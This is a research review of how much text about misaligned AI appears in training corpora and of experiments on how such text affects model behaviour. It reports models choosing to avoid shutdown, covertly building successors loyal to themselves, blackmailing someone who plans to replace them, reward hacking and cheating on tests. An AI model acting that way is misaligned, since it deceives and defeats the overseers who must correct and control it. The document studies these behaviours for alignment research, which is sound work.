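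The program ignores capitalization and searches the full text, so paired terms can be thousands of words apart. A news story about a robot that takes over dangerous work in a mine would match, and apparently so would an electrician's guide to transformers. Long documents are especially likely to match by accident. If each stretch of 1,000 tokens had a 2% chance of containing the word "robot", a book with 100 stretches would have an 87% chance of containing it.

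Tice and colleagues tuned the list on 529 documents they had labelled by hand, of which 230 were about misaligned AI or other intelligent beings in conflict with humans. They aimed to flag all 230 while removing less than 10% of the training data, so the 9.30% partly reflects that limit. With a 5% limit, they would have needed a shorter list that missed more of these documents, and the published figure would have been lower for the same data.

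The documents the list removed show how broadly it matched. Most flagged documents mentioned an intelligent entity together with a negative term, but the most frequent single keywords were technical, such as "machine learning" and "neural networks". The flagged text was mainly about science, software, biology and ecology, and military or government matters. A tutorial on training a neural network counts towards the 9.30% even if it doesn't describe how an AI behaves.

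9.30% is therefore an upper bound for text about misaligned AI, and probably a very loose one. It isn't strict, because the labelled documents were not a random sample of the web. Most came from DCLM pages with science-fiction terms, the forum LessWrong and a collection of AI safety writing. The list could miss a story whose murderous computer is called only "Margaret". Still, such misses would have to be very common to outweigh all the technical pages. The figure is also not an upper bound on all mentions of AI, since the word "AI" flags a document only when a second term also appears.

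Tice and colleagues don't report the list's precision (the share of flagged text that is about misaligned AI), which is needed to turn the bound into an estimate. If it were 3%, text about misaligned AI would make up 0.28% of the corpus. At that precision, labelling 500 flagged passages would turn up about 15 examples, enough to estimate that share of the corpus to within about 25%. One person could do this in a few days, since DCLM is public and the researchers plan to release the full list of terms.

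The 9.30% must be a share of tokens rather than documents, because removing 9.30% of 500 billion tokens leaves 453.5 billion, exactly the number of unique tokens the paper lists for the filtered corpus. The midtraining figures fit less well, since removing 7.88% of 50 billion leaves 46.1 billion, but the paper lists 46.6 billion. Across both stages, the unfiltered model's 550 billion training tokens include about 50 billion flagged tokens (46.5 billion + 3.9 billion).

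The researchers then brought the filtered corpus back up to 500 billion tokens by repeating documents drawn at random from what remained. The model therefore trained on the remaining text 1.10 times on average, with about one document in ten repeated. A model learns nearly as much from a second pass over a text as from the first, so the repetition should hardly affect a comparison with the unfiltered model.

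Applying these densities to a current model gives a very wide range of estimates. Olmo 3's main phase drew 4.51 trillion tokens from web pages, chosen with a classifier related to DCLM's. At the blocklist's rate, about 420 billion of those tokens would be flagged. At the 0.2% assumed for GPT-3's web pages, about 9 billion would be AI narrative. Labelling a few hundred passages from Olmo 3's training mix, which is public, would narrow the range a lot.

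### Tools for searching open corpora

Several public tools can count words and phrases in training data, but they differ in what they count. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) describes a search engine that counts how many documents in a corpus such as C4 contain a word or phrase. It also takes combined queries, such as a search for documents that contain both of two terms.

Infini-gram counts occurrences instead, so a story that uses the word "robot" 50 times adds 50 to the count. It searches a suffix array, the sorted list that some developers also use for deduplication, and calculates the count from the positions of the phrase's first and last entries. *Infini-gram* (2024) reports indexing 5 trillion tokens and counting a phrase in one large corpus in less than 20 milliseconds on average. The public service's documentation, *API Endpoint*, now lists indexes of the Pile, C4, Dolma and DCLM,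 as well as the 4.6 trillion tokens used to train one of the OLMo 2 models.

Infini-gram is difficult to use for AI narratives when a query combines terms. By default, it finds two terms together only if they are within 100 tokens of each other, and this limit can be raised to at most 1,000. If a term has more than 50,000 matches, the program checks a random subset and estimates the rest, and the estimate can be zero even for ordinary words such as "birds" and "oil". "Robot" and "kills" would both exceed 50,000 matches in a large corpus. *Counting Clues* (2025), which used infini-gram to count medical terms, found that capital letters and leading spaces change the results, so each term needs several spellings. It also notes that the tool accepts at most four alternatives at a time. Tice and colleagues' list has 128 entities and 336 terms that can go with them, which makes 43,008 pairs. Covering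 them would take 2,688 queries, each combining four entities with four terms, and overlaps between the results would then have to be subtracted. Scanning the text directly is simpler for a list like that.

*Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a compressed index that takes up 44% as much space as the text, compared with about 2 to 29 times as much for earlier exact-match indexes. This made it practical to index whole months of raw Common Crawl. Searches match characters rather than tokens, so a count for "robot" includes "robotics", and a count for "AI" includes every "MAIN" and "AIR" written in capitals.

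Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues (*Getting Your Indices in a Row*, 2025) indexed 8.6 trillion tokens of data for Apertus, an open Swiss model trained on about 15 trillion. Their search engine allows inexact matches, which would help find misspelled or inflected names. The index covers larger collections from which the developers then sampled, so it can show how often a term appears in those collections, but how often the model saw the term also depends on the mixture weights. So far they have used the index to search for slurs, obscenities and text about chemical weapons, but not for text about AI.

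Infini-News' *API v2* counts phrases in a crawl of news articles and can limit the search to particular years, up to 2026, so it could show how fast the density of AI news has changed. A density measured on this year's articles would greatly overestimate the density in GPT-3's training data, which predates ChatGPT.

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built a tool to find passages in the training data that match what a model has just written. If a model quotes a line about robots, OLMoTrace can find documents with that line, but it doesn't measure how much similar text there is. It also depends on exact wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on program code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens but fell far behind a rival method on those longer than 15, because each changed name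 broke up the match. It should have the same problem with a plot retold in different words.

The most relevant recent count made with these tools is in *Who Put the I in AI?*, which searched for phrases that report an AI's speech, such as "the chatbot said" and "the AI responded". They occur 138 times in the Pile and 1,415 times in a version of Dolma, or 0.36 and 0.54 times per billion tokens. These phrases are clear signs of AI narrative, but they find only a tiny part of it. Even if each match in Dolma represented a separate passage of 1,000 tokens, the total would be 0.00005% of the corpus. The blocklist's rate for DCLM is about 170,000 times as high. The true share must lie between the rate for a few exact phrases and the rate for 685 loosely combined terms, which is a very wide range.

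### Common errors

The easiest mistake is to count in the raw crawl, because it is easy to search. Infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint* lists 893,632 occurrences of the phrase "University of Washington" in the Common Crawl for January 2025 and 3,202,538 in DCLM. That is 98 and 192 occurrences per gigabyte of text. Much of the difference is probably due to language, since DCLM is an English corpus and the crawl is not. Whatever the reason, a researcher who used the crawl's density for a model trained on DCLM would underestimate the phrase's frequency by a factor of about two. Readers can recognize this error when an estimate is based on a monthly crawl and gives the same density for models with different filters.

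Another mistake is to count every keyword match as a narrative about AI. The usual sign is an estimate of several percent reported without the search's precision (the share of matches that are actually narratives). The quickest check is to read 50 randomly chosen matches. If most are tutorials, job advertisements or product pages, the count measures mentions of AI at best.

Another common mistake is to multiply a share of documents by a total in tokens. Hamilton and Mimno report that 33 million of Olmo 3's 3.89 billion training documents, or 0.85%, are labeled "Literature". If those documents were three times as long as the average, literature would be about 2.5% of the tokens. A percentage with no unit is a warning sign, though other figures in the same paper sometimes show which unit is meant, as they do for Tice and colleagues' 9.30%. Token totals also depend on the tokenizer. *What's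 In My Big Data?* reports 154 billion tokens for C4, while infini-gram reports 198 billion for the same 365 million documents.

The last error is to estimate exposure from only one stage of training. *Who Put the I in AI?* found the phrase "as an AI language model" only 0.28 times per billion tokens in Dolma. The rate was about 2,660 per billion in the example conversations that OLMo 2's developers used after the base model was finished, and about 4,910 per billion in their collection of preferred and rejected answers. OLMo 2's pretraining was 4 trillion tokens long, so at Dolma's rate it would contain about 1,100 occurrences. One pass over each of the two later collections, which total only 1.2 billion tokens, would add about 4,300. A count of the pretraining text alone would therefore miss about four fifths of the total. Readers can spot this error by comparing the number of tokens behind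 the estimate with the developer's total for all stages, and by checking that the estimate includes the late stages, however short they are.

Even a complete count of training text may not predict how it affects a model's behaviour. Hamilton and Mimno asked four current models for 20,000 stories and found that 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words, among them "lighthouse" and the name "Elias". These words are rare in Olmo 3's pretraining data. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in its later training data contain any of them, too few to explain how often they appear in the models' stories. Hamilton and Mimno suspect that the last stages of training steer models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, and so towards a few safe kinds of story. Researchers therefore have to compare the amount of AI narrative in a model's training data with the model's behaviour in experiments.

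## Experiments that change how much AI text a model reads

Tice and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether text about AI changes how a model behaves. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. The first model got ordinary data. For the second, they used their blocklist to remove most text about AI. The third and fourth got the ordinary data plus about 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic documents, roughly 1% of each stage. The third model's documents show an AI choosing a harmful action, while the fourth's show an AI behaving well when faced with the same kind of choice.

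### The questions and the results

The test has 4,174 questions. Each describes a situation and offers the model two actions, one aligned (in keeping with what its developers intend) and one misaligned. The misaligned action always has some practical appeal, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. In one question, the model is designing its own successor. It can make the successor follow the developers' goals, or make the successor follow the model's own values while appearing to follow the developers' goals.

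Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the questions from blog posts, essays and podcast transcripts about AI safety, and 1,503 from a textbook. For each article-based question, other language models then wrote about 2,800 documents of each kind, in the form of news reports, research papers, lecture transcripts, film plots and so on. Tice and colleagues had no documents written for the textbook questions, so those show whether an effect carries over to new situations. These are the percentages of misaligned choices before any training as an assistant:

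| Training data | Article-based questions | Textbook-based questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| AI text filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned-AI text added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned-AI text added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. The blocklist removed about 50 billion tokens, nine times as many as the synthetic documents contained, and lowered the article-based rate by 14 points, while the aligned documents lowered it by 36. Much of what the blocklist removed was technical writing, so the comparison is less lopsided than the token counts make it look. Tice and colleagues also point out that many of their aligned documents describe an AI considering the harmful option and rejecting it. The filtered model had read almost nothing about AIs in such situations, whether they behaved well or badly.

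Doing both brought the article-based rate down to 4%, but the extra benefit of filtering mostly disappeared after further training.

The unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. It also favoured one answer position more strongly than the other models did. Tice and colleagues averaged over both orders of the options, so this position bias pulls the score towards 50%. Some of the apparent benefit of filtering could therefore come from weaker position bias. The 9% for the model with aligned documents is much too low to explain this way.

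### Text that arrives late

Tice and colleagues also trained versions that got only 500 million synthetic tokens, either spread through midtraining or packed into an extra billion tokens at the very end, where they made up half of the text. The table gives misaligned choices on the article-based questions, first for the base models and then after post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant:

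| Synthetic text | Tokens | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 45% | 35% |
| Misaligned, throughout | 5.5B | 51% | 27% |
| Misaligned, midtraining only | 0.5B | 67% | 45% |
| Misaligned, at the very end | 0.5B | 74% | 46% |
| Aligned, throughout | 5.5B | 9% | 13% |
| Aligned, midtraining only | 0.5B | 6% | 24% |
| Aligned, at the very end | 0.5B | 1% | 15% |

The base models changed most when they got the synthetic text only in midtraining, even though they read only about a tenth as much of it. Recency can't be the whole explanation, because the models that got synthetic text throughout training read the same 500 million tokens in midtraining. They had also read another 5 billion beforehand, and this made the effect smaller. The model with misaligned text throughout became noticeably more aligned early in midtraining, although the share of misaligned documents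 in its data stayed the same. Tice and colleagues have no clear explanation for this.

Most of the base models reached their final rates fairly early in midtraining, so far fewer than 500 million tokens might have been enough.

After post-training, placing aligned text late no longer gave an advantage. The model trained with aligned text throughout did best, at 13%, but the one that got it only at the very end came close, at 15%. A developer can therefore get most of the effect by training a finished base model on a little aligned text, which would cost far less than starting again.

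After post-training, the model that had read 5.5 billion tokens about misaligned AIs made misaligned choices 27% of the time, compared with 35% for the unfiltered model. It also made fewer misaligned choices on the textbook questions and with every system prompt (a standing instruction to the model) that the researchers tried. The researchers suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that represents it clearly. But a model that read the misaligned text only at the end still did worse than the unfiltered one after post-training.

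Among the three models that read misaligned text, the one with eleven times the exposure behaved best after post-training, and it was the only one to behave better than the model that had read no added text. An estimate of effective exposure would have been badly wrong about this result. Predicting behaviour from exposure requires at least a separate total for each stage of training.

### Limits of the experiment

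Each version of the model was trained only once. The paper's error bars show variation between eight ways of asking the questions, so they don't show how much the results would change if the same model were trained again. Each run cost about $35,000, which explains why there weren't more. A difference of a few points between two models, such as the rise from 45% to 51%, could easily be random variation from training.

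The models were also small and well behind the best ones of their time. They were tested on picking a letter in response to a short scenario, which is much simpler than carrying out a deception over many steps. Their post-training was fairly simple too. It used example conversations and pairs of better and worse answers, but no reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks. Its safety examples mostly covered refusing harmful requests from users rather than an AI seeking power.

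The most serious limitation, at least for estimating the effect of ordinary stories, is that language models wrote the synthetic documents around the test questions. The textbook questions are a partial check, since no documents matched them. But Claude wrote both sets of questions, both come from the AI safety literature, and both offer the same kind of choice. A model could do well on the textbook questions by learning that the AI in this kind of text picks the cautious option.

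A smaller experiment in the same paper suggests that the match mattered a lot. Tice and colleagues tried two collections of fiction in midtraining, using models whose other data they had filtered. One was 881 million tokens of out-of-copyright novels rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. The other was 28,872 stories (346 million tokens) about a virtuous character whose name was a newly invented token. Both did much worse than the targeted documents.

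The researchers offer several explanations. One is that most of a novel's tokens describe scenery, plot and other characters. Another is that the lessons of a gentle story may be too remote from a decision about sabotage for a 6.9-billion-parameter model to connect the two. Either way, a token from a robot novel probably affects the model less than a token from a short article about what an AI chose and why. This is another reason to count passages instead of whole books.

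### OpenAI's test on a larger model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tests the same idea with a training process closer to a commercial one. The researchers took a model the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, after ordinary pretraining. They trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' aligned documents, about 340 million tokens, and another on the same amount of misaligned documents. A third copy got neither. They then trained all three with reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and similar problems, but left out safety training so that it wouldn't hide or distort the documents' effect.

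As expected, of the three models, the one trained on aligned documents did best on Tice and colleagues' own questions, and the one trained on misaligned documents did worst. The gaps between the models were smaller than in the original experiment, and smaller still on the textbook questions. All three also did much better than Tice and colleagues' models had.

The pattern did not hold on tests that looked less like the documents. OpenAI ran seven conversational tests, including one for deception that used real ChatGPT traffic and one in which the model could blackmail someone who planned to replace it. On five of them, the models trained on aligned and misaligned documents had similar results. The model trained on aligned documents did better on the blackmail test, but the one trained on misaligned documents did better on a test of concern for people's long-term wellbeing. Both models matched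 or beat the one with no added documents on every test.

OpenAI also ran agentic tests, in which a model takes a series of actions. In some, the model could break rules secretly, and in others it could pass programming problems only by cheating. The model with aligned documents did best on some tests and worst on another. On average, the three models did not differ significantly.

Imitation alone can't easily explain the conversation results, because reading about bad AIs helped about as much as reading about good ones. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document make alignment more salient to the model, and perhaps help it learn good behaviour faster in later training. Tice and colleagues explain their own odd result with misaligned text in a similar way. OpenAI also raises the less comfortable possibility that the documents taught the models to recognise when they are being tested.

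Both papers can be right. Tice and colleagues found large effects when they tested models that had no reinforcement learning on choices very similar to those in their documents. OpenAI found a smaller effect on similar choices and almost none on choices less like those in the documents.

OpenAI also concedes that 340 million tokens may have been too few, or that the text may need to come earlier. The amount looks reasonable compared with Tice and colleagues' experiment, in which 500 million tokens at the very end nearly eliminated misaligned choices in their base model. OpenAI's documents were even more concentrated, with no other text mixed in. But its model had probably read far more in pretraining, and nobody knows whether a model that has read more also needs more of these documents. Having too few tokens also wouldn't obviously explain why the two opposite kinds of document had such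 similar effects.

### Other experiments on dose

Kutasov and colleagues got results with far less text. They trained a Claude base model on 14 million tokens of stories, about a hundred novels' worth, in which AIs follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how the model should act. The stories weren't about blackmail or sabotage, but they significantly reduced misaligned actions in tests that gave the model a chance to do such things. A larger set of documents about the constitution, together with stories, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Models trained on more of this material generally did better, although the smaller sets also differed somewhat in content.

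Fiction worked for Anthropic but mostly failed for Tice and colleagues. Anthropic's models were more capable, which may have helped them apply a story to a new situation. Anthropic's stories also explained the character's reasoning, and many showed the character handling criticism or setting boundaries in ordinary conversations. Kutasov and colleagues aren't sure which features matter, and think any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work.

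The effect of Anthropic's documents also lasted through reinforcement learning, which seems to conflict with OpenAI's result. But Anthropic used training tasks that rewarded harmless behaviour, while OpenAI used mathematics and code and left safety out. The documents may need later training that builds on them. Consistent with this, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which description of their intended behaviour they had been trained on beforehand.

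*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) varied the amount of text about AI most widely, from 1 million to 1 billion tokens, in models with up to 110 billion parameters. The researchers invented a world in which AI dispatchers assign crews to trading voyages. They trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who pick the cheapest crew. They then fine-tuned every model on 8,192 examples in which the two approaches lead to the same choice, and tested the models on cases in which the approaches lead to different choices.

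With 190 million tokens of documents, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time if it had read about the charter, and chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time if it had read about profit. So the documents determined what the model learned from ambiguous examples. But changing 164 of the 8,192 examples to favour profit reduced how often the model that had read about the charter followed it from 90% to 13%, even though those 164 examples contained less than a thousandth as much text as the documents. Across the models, changing the mix of examples had a larger effect than even large changes in the amount of document text.

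The model trained with the 164 changed examples still described the charter favorably in conversation, so a test made up only of questions about its views would have missed the change.

Baines and colleagues also tested two charter rules that appeared in the documents but never in the fine-tuning examples. Training on the documents raised the largest model's compliance with those rules from 19% to 53%. The gain was smaller when the documents described the rules without showing a dispatcher applying them. The smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, showed no effect at any amount of text they tried, up to 50 million tokens. As with Tice and colleagues, most of the results come from a single run, and assigning crews to voyages is much simpler than deciding whether to deceive someone.

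Model size doesn't have a simple effect either. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) found that training on 300 million tokens about AIs that misbehave only in a specially labelled setting reduced later misalignment in a 120-billion-parameter model, but not reliably in related models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters.

### Other experiments on timing

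Unlike Tice and colleagues, Minder and colleagues held the amount of text fixed and changed only when the model trained on it. They took about a tenth of their training documents and added comments in the voice of an AI assistant judging the document by a set of principles. The comments averaged 53 tokens and made up 0.55% of the training text. One model trained on them throughout pretraining, and another only at the end.

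The model trained on the comments from the start followed the principles better than the one trained on them only later, and it made safer choices in moral dilemmas that the comments had not covered. Its advantage in these dilemmas grew from about 4 percentage points in a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens to 19 points in a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion. The model trained on the comments later resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to trick a model into breaking its rules) as well or better.

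This early advantage seems to contradict Tice and colleagues' finding that late text works best, but the conflict is mostly with their results for base models. Minder and colleagues tested their models after post-training, and Tice and colleagues' post-trained models also had the lowest rate of misaligned choices when aligned text was spread throughout training. The early advantage also depended on post-training that used the same assistant voice as the comments. It grew between the two runs, but both model size and training length changed, so it's unclear which caused the growth.

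In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, introducing safety data at the start, after 20% of training or after 60%. The safety data included harmful web pages rewritten with warnings and examples of refusals. With ordinary text generation, the models that first saw this data at 20% or 60% were usually the safest. With a method that steers the model away from text it predicts to be harmful, introducing the data at the start was best. Models that started later also saw less safety data in total, so the results don't separate the effect of timing from the effect of amount. The experiments tested harmful content in general, and applying the results to stories about robots would be a stretch.

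### The sceptical case

*We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* (AI Futures Project, 2025), which predates most of these experiments, argues that stories about dangerous AI have little effect on real models. The group had a stake in the question because it had published a detailed scenario in which AI escapes human control, and critics had warned that the scenario might help bring about what it described.

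Its main argument is that post-training matters much more than pretraining. Claude mostly behaves like the assistant Anthropic trained it to be, not like the robots of science fiction. It even seems to share Anthropic's interest in animal welfare, which few fictional robots do. The group also expected reinforcement learning to take up a growing share of training and so to have more influence on a model's values, although it admitted that the link between share and influence was a guess.

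The main evidence is a 2025 experiment by Hu at Anthropic. After fine-tuning on invented documents about its own habit of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, Claude did it more. But simple post-training removed most of the effect, and the documents stood out far more in fine-tuning than they would in a web crawl.

OpenAI's results and those of Baines and colleagues support this argument, since later training overwhelmed the documents' effect in both. A finding by Tice and colleagues also supports it. They spread misaligned text through the whole of training, which is the closest match to a web full of frightening stories, and after post-training it did no harm on their test.

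The best reply to the sceptics is that post-training doesn't cover everything. Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude 4 fell back on what it had learned in pretraining because its safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations, while the blackmail tests had it act on its own with tools. They also found that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one test scenario when the AI in it had a name other than Claude. That fits the idea that the model was drawing on a more general notion of what AIs do, though it doesn't show that the notion came from fiction. Claude's good behaviour in everyday use is therefore weaker evidence than the sceptics suggest, because the model could still fall back on such a notion in an unusual situation.

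Natural text about AI also had some effect after post-training in Tice and colleagues' models. With no system prompt, there was little difference between the filtered model, which made misaligned choices 31% of the time, and the unfiltered one, at 35%. With a system prompt describing the models as AI assistants, the rates were 31% and 41%.

AI Futures Project also calls any single piece of writing "a drop in the ocean", and a rough calculation supports this. A scenario of 30,000 words has about 39,000 tokens. If a model read it 56 times, as with the much-copied essay in the top tier of Olmo 3's web pages, that would come to 2.2 million tokens. Tice and colleagues added 2,500 times as much misaligned text, and the rate of misaligned choices rose by 6 points on one set of questions and did not rise on the other. Commentary and retellings would add to the scenario's total, but only an enormous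 amount would change the conclusion. The argument is much weaker for the whole genre, since thousands of stories with the same plot could add up.

Later results only partly support the group's practical advice. The group recommended that developers who worry about such text filter it out rather than ask people to stop writing about AI risk. Filtering helped in Tice and colleagues' base models, but adding good examples helped far more. The group had also anticipated this, arguing that if bad stories can make a model worse, a million good ones should make it better.

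### Books and forums

Except for those that filtered data, these experiments all added text that language models had written for the purpose. None of them changed the weight of a natural source. Nobody has trained one model on twice as many novels as another, or half as many forum threads, and compared how the two behave as AIs.

The filtered models come closest, because Tice and colleagues made them by removing natural text. But the blocklist removed novels, news, safety research and programming tutorials together, so the drop from 45% to 31% can't be attributed to science fiction or any other single kind of text.

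Synthetic documents are also far more concentrated than the text a developer can add by changing a mixture weight. Suppose a developer doubles the weight of books from 10% to 20% in a run of 550 billion tokens. If 1% of book text is AI narrative, this adds 550 million tokens of it, a tenth of what Tice and colleagues added. Some of those tokens would be about friendly robots and some about murderous ones. The change would also add more than 54 billion tokens of other book text and remove the same amount of web text. If the model then behaved differently, the AI narrative would be only one of many possible causes.

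A cleaner test would keep the weight of books fixed and swap novels about AI for other novels of similar length and quality. *Rewriting History* (2025) describes a similar experiment with facts. Adding training documents related to a particular fact consistently made the model more likely to learn it, and removing them consistently made it less likely. But adding documents did not guarantee that the model would learn the fact, and removing them did not always prevent it.

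The effect of repetition is also untested. Tice and colleagues added about as much synthetic text as their collection contained, so their models probably read most of the documents only once. With a famous story, a model reads the same plot many times in copies and retellings. To find out whether repetition has the same effect as variety, researchers would need to train one model on a thousand different stories and another on ten stories repeated a hundred times each, with the same number of tokens in both.
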